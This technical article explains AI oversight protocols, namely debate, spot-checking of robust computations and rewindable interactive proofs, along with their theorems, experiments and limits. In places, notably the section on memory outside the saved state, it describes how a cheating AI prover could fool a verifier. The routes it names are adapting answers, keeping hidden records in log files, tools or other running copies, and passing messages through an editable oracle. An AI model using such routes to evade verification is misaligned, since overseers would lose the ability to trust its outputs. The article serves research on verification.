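In general, Bob can compute figures that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, however obscure her argument is. His computation repeatedly tests the figures against Alice's own strategy. An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument is *stable*. This means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for a small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has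 ρ = 4. The protocol rejects correct arguments that have no stable form. Defining stability with conditional probabilities caused an error in the original main theorem, which a version from July 2026 corrects.

The published bounds guarantee savings only in a narrow range. Each level of splitting into q parts multiplies the length of the full argument by q and the bound on Bob's work by ρ², so savings require ρ² to be less than q. With ρ = 4, q must be at least 17. The bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about two quadrillion when q = 17. Training might produce a good estimator with far less work, but the theorem does not guarantee it. This form of debate also gives up counterarguments, and UK AISI lists how to bring them back as an open problem.

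The contract remains the hardest case. The probability that at least one of q parts is wrong is at most qε, so ρ never needs to exceed q. The claim that every clause is acceptable requires ρ = q, because one bad clause makes it false. By these bounds, prover–estimator debate saves nothing on such a contract.

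## Spot-checking robust computations: the protocols of 2026

With a single prover, the verifier needs far fewer questions if the computation is robust, meaning that its result changes only when many answers do. The prover cannot save the verifier many questions if one false answer can reverse the result, as in a review that approves a contract only if every clause is acceptable. Two papers from 2026 give protocols for robust computations that do not need a second prover to argue the other side. *How to Avoid Debate*, from July, showed that such protocols are possible. In October, Guan and colleagues reduced the work the verifier does besides asking questions by letting it return the prover to an earlier state.

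### Robust computations

Suppose a program asks an oracle N yes-or-no questions. We can instead run the program with any list of N answers. An answer in the list is wrong if the oracle would have given a different answer to the question the program asks at that point. The program is *ε-robust* on an input if every list with at most εN wrong answers leads to the same output as the oracle's answers.

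If 650 of 1,000 lawyers vote yes, for example, changing any 149 answers still leaves a yes majority, so the vote is 0.149-robust. With 501 yes votes, changing one of them removes the majority. *How to Avoid Debate* requires ε-robustness for every input, with the same ε, while Guan and colleagues require it only for the input being checked.

The condition is harder to meet when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first answer determines whether a contract falls under English or French law, and the program then asks 999 questions about that law. If the first answer is wrongly "French" and the other 999 are correct about French law, only one entry in the list is false, but the verdict may be wrong.

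### Why about 1/ε checks are enough

Suppose the prover claims a false output and supports it with a list of answers from which the program does produce that output. By robustness, a list with at most εN false entries would have led to the true output, so more than εN entries must be false. A random entry is then false with probability above ε, so t random checks all miss the false entries with probability at most (1 − ε)^t.

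With 1/ε checks, this probability is about 37%, and it falls exponentially with the number of checks. For ε = 0.01, 2,759 checks reduce it to 2^-40, whether the program's run involves a million questions or a billion.

The checks compare answers with the oracle, but they do not show that the claimed output follows from those answers. A prover could list a million true answers and then claim the wrong result. It could also substitute a more convenient query, for instance by recording a true answer about clause 3 where the program would have queried clause 617. The verifier could detect both by running the program on the list, but it would then have to process all N answers.

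The prover therefore has to prove this part too. With the answers in a list, the rest of the program is an ordinary computation, and the usual encodings work for it.

### Questions that do not depend on earlier answers

The simplest protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* covers programs whose questions depend only on the input. It uses an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads about 1/ε positions of a long string and rejects any string that differs from every acceptable one in more than a fraction ε of its positions. Here the string is the true list of questions and answers, and a list is acceptable if the program outputs "yes" when run on it. If the correct output is "no", robustness means the true list is more than ε away from every acceptable list, so the verifier will almost certainly reject.

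The verifier does not have the true list, so it asks the prover for the entries it needs. It checks each answer with one oracle query, and uses the GKR protocol, which checks a circuit layer by layer, to confirm that the query is the one the program would make. Only true entries pass both checks, so the prover does not have to commit to a list.

The verifier's running time includes a term εND, where D is the depth of the circuit. A computation that is ε-robust is also robust for any smaller ε, so the verifier can reduce this term by asking the oracle more questions. However, the sum εND + 1/ε is never less than 2√(ND). For N = 1,000,000 questions and D = 20, this minimum is about 9,000 steps, before logarithmic factors.

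### Checksums for questions that depend on earlier answers

GKR cannot confirm a question that depends on an earlier answer, because deriving the question involves the oracle. A more general protocol sorts the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The verifier starts at the last level, samples entries there, and runs another proof of proximity to check that their questions follow from the answers in the levels below. It repeats this down to the first level, where the questions depend only on the input.

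The final output may be robust even though individual questions are not. A prover could change a few answers in the first level, too few for the proof of proximity to detect, to justify a different question in the second level. It could even choose the change after learning which entries the verifier requests.

To prevent this, the prover first sends a *checksum* of each level's list. Any two different lists close to the same list have different checksums, so at most one list near the correct one matches the checksum the prover sent.

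If the prover may change at most one of a million yes-or-no answers, a 20-bit checksum is enough to distinguish any two lists it could produce. To compute the checksum, we number the answers from 1, write the number of each "yes" answer in binary, and add these numbers bit by bit modulo 2. Two different lists that each differ from the original in at most one place differ from each other in one or two places. If they differ only at place i, their checksums differ by i, which is not zero because the numbering starts at 1. If they differ at i and j, their checksums differ by the bitwise sum of i and j, which is not zero because i and j are different numbers.

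To allow for more changes, the protocol uses Reed–Solomon checksums, whose length grows roughly in proportion to εN. These checksums commit the prover to a single nearby list without cryptography.

### A succinct argument for robust computations

With a Merkle tree, the verifier can avoid most of this work, but the guarantee then holds only against provers with limited computing power. The prover runs the program, builds a tree over all N pairs of questions and answers, and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list of pairs that matches the root, and that the program, given the answers in the list, asks exactly the listed questions and outputs "yes". The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and asks the oracle their questions. If more than εN entries are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most e^-2, or about 14%.

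### One question to a low-degree oracle

Another protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial O, which the verifier can query at any field element. The prover constructs a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the program's questions, and computes F(z) = O(G(z)), whose values at the same points are the answers. It commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the program outputs "yes" with these questions and answers.

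The verifier picks a random field element u, obtains G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and uses its only oracle query to check that O(G(u)) = F(u). If even one answer is false, F and O(G) are different polynomials and agree at few points. With a million queries, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, the verifier misses the difference with probability below 2^-101. The prover does the extra work. It may need 100 million oracle queries to construct F, while the program itself makes only a million.

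The table gives the verifier's costs without constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the input and d the number of levels:

| Computation | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level | εND + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D | all provers |
| Robust, d levels | d(εND + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD | all provers |
| Robust, with a Merkle tree | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant | bounded provers |
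| Any, with a low-degree oracle | n | 1 | log n | bounded provers |

### Returning the prover to a saved state

A Merkle tree stops the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's earlier questions. Guan and colleagues do the same by controlling the machine that runs the prover. An AI model is a program, so whoever runs it can save its full state and restore it later. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the verifier may return the prover to any earlier point in the conversation and continue differently from there, and the prover remembers nothing that happened after that point.

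This turns any interactive oracle proof into a practical protocol without hashing:

1. The prover computes its next proof string but does not send it, and the verifier saves the prover's state.
2. Whenever the verifier wants to read a position in that string, it restores the saved state and asks for the symbol at that position.

Each answer can depend only on the saved state and the position. The answers that the prover would give from that state, one for every position, therefore form a string that is fixed before the verifier asks for anything. The verifier's conversation with a cheating prover is identical to one in which the prover had written this string down in advance, so the soundness error is the same as that of the interactive oracle proof, however much computing power the prover has.

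The copies used for cross-examination in debate are a forerunner of this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano saved a copy whenever a debater made a statement, so the copy had no information about the rest of the debate.

The older check, which repeats one of q questions to a second prover, is much weaker. Guan and colleagues bound the resulting soundness error by 1 − (1 − s)/q, where s is the error with rewinding. For 100 questions and a very small s, the bound is about 0.99, and reducing it to 2^-40 would take about 2,759 repetitions.

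### The main theorem

The prover first encodes the whole record of the robust computation, including the oracle's claimed answers. It then uses an interactive oracle proof to show that this string is close to the encoding of a record in which the program produces the claimed output from those answers. The verifier picks random oracle calls, recovers each question and answer from the encoded record with the prover's help, and puts the questions to the oracle.

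A false claim can survive in only three ways:

- The string is not close to any valid encoding, and the interactive oracle proof fails to notice. The probability of this is at most 1/12.
- The string is close to a valid encoding, but the verifier recovers wrong bits from it, which also has probability at most 1/12.
- The verifier recovers the right bits, but happens to pick only true answers. With about 1.8/ε checks, this has probability at most 1/6.

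The total error is at most one third. The verifier can reduce it below 2^-40 by running the protocol 26 times, restoring the prover's initial state before each run.

The theorem covers any program written as a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits, if the program's oracle queries are short. The verifier reads the circuit once in advance. It then spends time proportional to n + m + 1/ε on each input, up to logarithmic factors, and makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation, plus a term of about 1/ε.

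### No memory outside the saved state

The guarantee fails if a cheating prover has any storage that the verifier does not restore. A prover that can write to an outside file can record the verifier's questions and invent consistent answers, just as a prover that has not committed to anything can.

For a real AI system, the verifier would have to block or restore many kinds of memory, including log files, tools that keep their own records and other running copies of the model. The saved state must also include the model's source of randomness. The prover can also use the oracle to pass messages from one run to the next if the oracle is a web page that the prover can edit, or a person who remembers earlier conversations. The theorem excludes this by defining an oracle as a fixed function whose answers do not depend on earlier questions.

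### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image. It is right 59.4% of the time when the pixels are chosen at random. The program queries the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether a majority of the predictions match a proposed digit.

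They ran the protocol once for each of 50 images and each program size, with a soundness error of 2^-40. The median results for some of the sizes were:

| Oracle calls in the program | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Time to run the program directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple of this | Prover's time, as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2 | 117 |
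| 2^22 | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

Across all sizes, the verifier made between 74 and 80 checks, which agrees with the theory. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, and the implementation uses the smallest t for which (1 − ε)^t is at most 2^-41. This gives 80 checks for ε = 0.30, 77 for 0.31 and 74 for 0.32. The spare bit leaves room for errors in the rest of the protocol.

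The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle calls. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, and looking one up took less than a quarter of a nanosecond. If each answer took a person one minute, the largest program would take about 128 years of work, and the verifier's 80 questions would take 80 minutes. The honest prover would still need all 67 million answers.

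The researchers selected images on which the program was robust, keeping the first 50 test images, in order, for which the smallest program accepted the correct digit and ε was at least 1/8. An ε of 0.31 means about 81% of the guesses are correct, well above the classifier's overall rate of 59.4%. The experiment therefore does not show that typical images would meet the condition.

The program is also so simple that the verifier does not need a prover. The verifier could find the majority answer by asking the classifier random questions. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this would take about as many questions as their protocol. By a standard bound, 115 questions would be enough for an error of 2^-40 when 81% of the guesses agree. A prover is useful only when the program does more than count the answers, or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment tested neither case.

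### The comparison with a SNARG

A second experiment measured how much time the prover saves by not using cryptography. Flock is a fast SNARG for proving many evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3, a computation without an oracle. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's interactive oracle proof but replaced the Merkle trees with rewinding. Their prover was about 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 for the largest batch.

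Three changes explain the difference. First, the prover no longer computes hashes for a Merkle tree. Second, it computes part of each proof string only when the verifier asks for it, which is impossible with a Merkle tree because the root depends on every symbol. Third, because the prover cannot retry offline, the researchers aimed for an error of 2^-40 instead of Flock's 128-bit target, which also let them use a smaller field. The lower security target suits an interactive protocol, but it accounts for some of the speed.

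The measurements don't include the work of saving and restoring the prover. The verifier has to restore the prover before every question, which for a large AI model would mean copying its state each time.

### Can redundancy make human judgments robust?

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right does not mean much. Where a task is not robust, the paper suggests adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. It leaves open how to make this precise and which realistic tasks are robust.

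This kind of redundancy does not help enough with the contract. Suppose the client asks 101 lawyers about each of the 1,000 clauses and approves the contract if every clause gets a majority. Changing just 51 of the 101,000 answers can reverse the verdict on one clause, and therefore on the whole contract. The procedure tolerates only 50 false answers, so ε is about 0.0005. The verifier needs about 2,020 checks for even a 63% chance of catching a false claim, more than the 1,000 questions it would take to ask one lawyer about every clause. Majority votes protect against errors scattered at random, but a cheating prover can put all its false answers on the clause that decides the verdict.

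The client could instead make each clause affect many answers. Suppose that for each question, a lawyer reads 100 random clauses and says whether all of them are acceptable, and the contract passes if fewer than 5% of the answers are "no". One bad clause appears in about 10% of the groups, so this procedure is about 0.05-robust whether the contract is good or has a bad clause. About 20 checks now give a 63% chance of catching a false claim, but each requires reading 100 clauses, for a total of 2,000, twice the length of the contract. Changing the group size does not change this total.

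Guan and colleagues motivate their work with a similar task, in which a language model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. A single memo can prove a violation, so a finding that the company broke no law depends on every page.

Barnes and Christiano had already reached a similar conclusion from human debates about physics questions. Random checking can verify only an argument that is short enough for the checker to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

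### Errors that people share

Majority votes work well when people's errors are independent. If each of 101 lawyers is wrong about a clause with probability 20%, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability below one in a billion. But if a misleading clause deceives 80% of lawyers, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and asking more lawyers makes a wrong majority even more likely.

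The theorems guarantee only that the output agrees with the oracle, so shared errors do not contradict them. If most lawyers misread a clause in the same way, the result can be robust but wrong, and an honest prover will prove it. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, similarly argues that systematic human bias can make the underlying procedure unsafe before anyone applies a protocol to it.

The verifier also cannot easily tell whether errors are independent. In prover–estimator debate, a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence is meant to make arguments stable. According to the blog post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the debate's designers concede that questions to the oracle cannot verify that independence.

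Rephrasing a question may produce little independent evidence. In tests reported in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests, and four of 48 when the researchers paraphrased its instructions. If people are similarly consistent, a majority vote over several phrasings will mostly repeat the first answer, including its mistakes.

### When the assumption is wrong

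A verifier that wrongly assumes robustness may accept a false claim. But in prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to ensure that an honest prover can win, so a false claim is no easier to defend without it.

For a vote, the verifier can avoid the assumption by having the program report its margin. If the prover's list shows 81% "yes" and the checks rule out the possibility that 31% or more of the entries are false, then the true majority is "yes". For more complicated programs, working out how many answers would have to change to alter the output can be harder than running the program.

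The protocols can also reject honest provers. They assume that an honest prover knows every answer the oracle would give, but an AI model can only predict what people would say. If it is right 99% of the time, all 77 checks succeed with probability 46%. The verifier could allow some mismatches, because 1% of this prover's answers are false, far below the 31% that a false claim requires. With 230 checks and a limit of 23 mismatches, the honest prover would almost always pass, and a list with more than 31% false answers would pass with probability below 2^-40. The published protocols reject after a single mismatch.

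All these protocols also require an exact program that specifies which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to check an AI system's work on tasks that people do not know how to do and cannot write such a program for.
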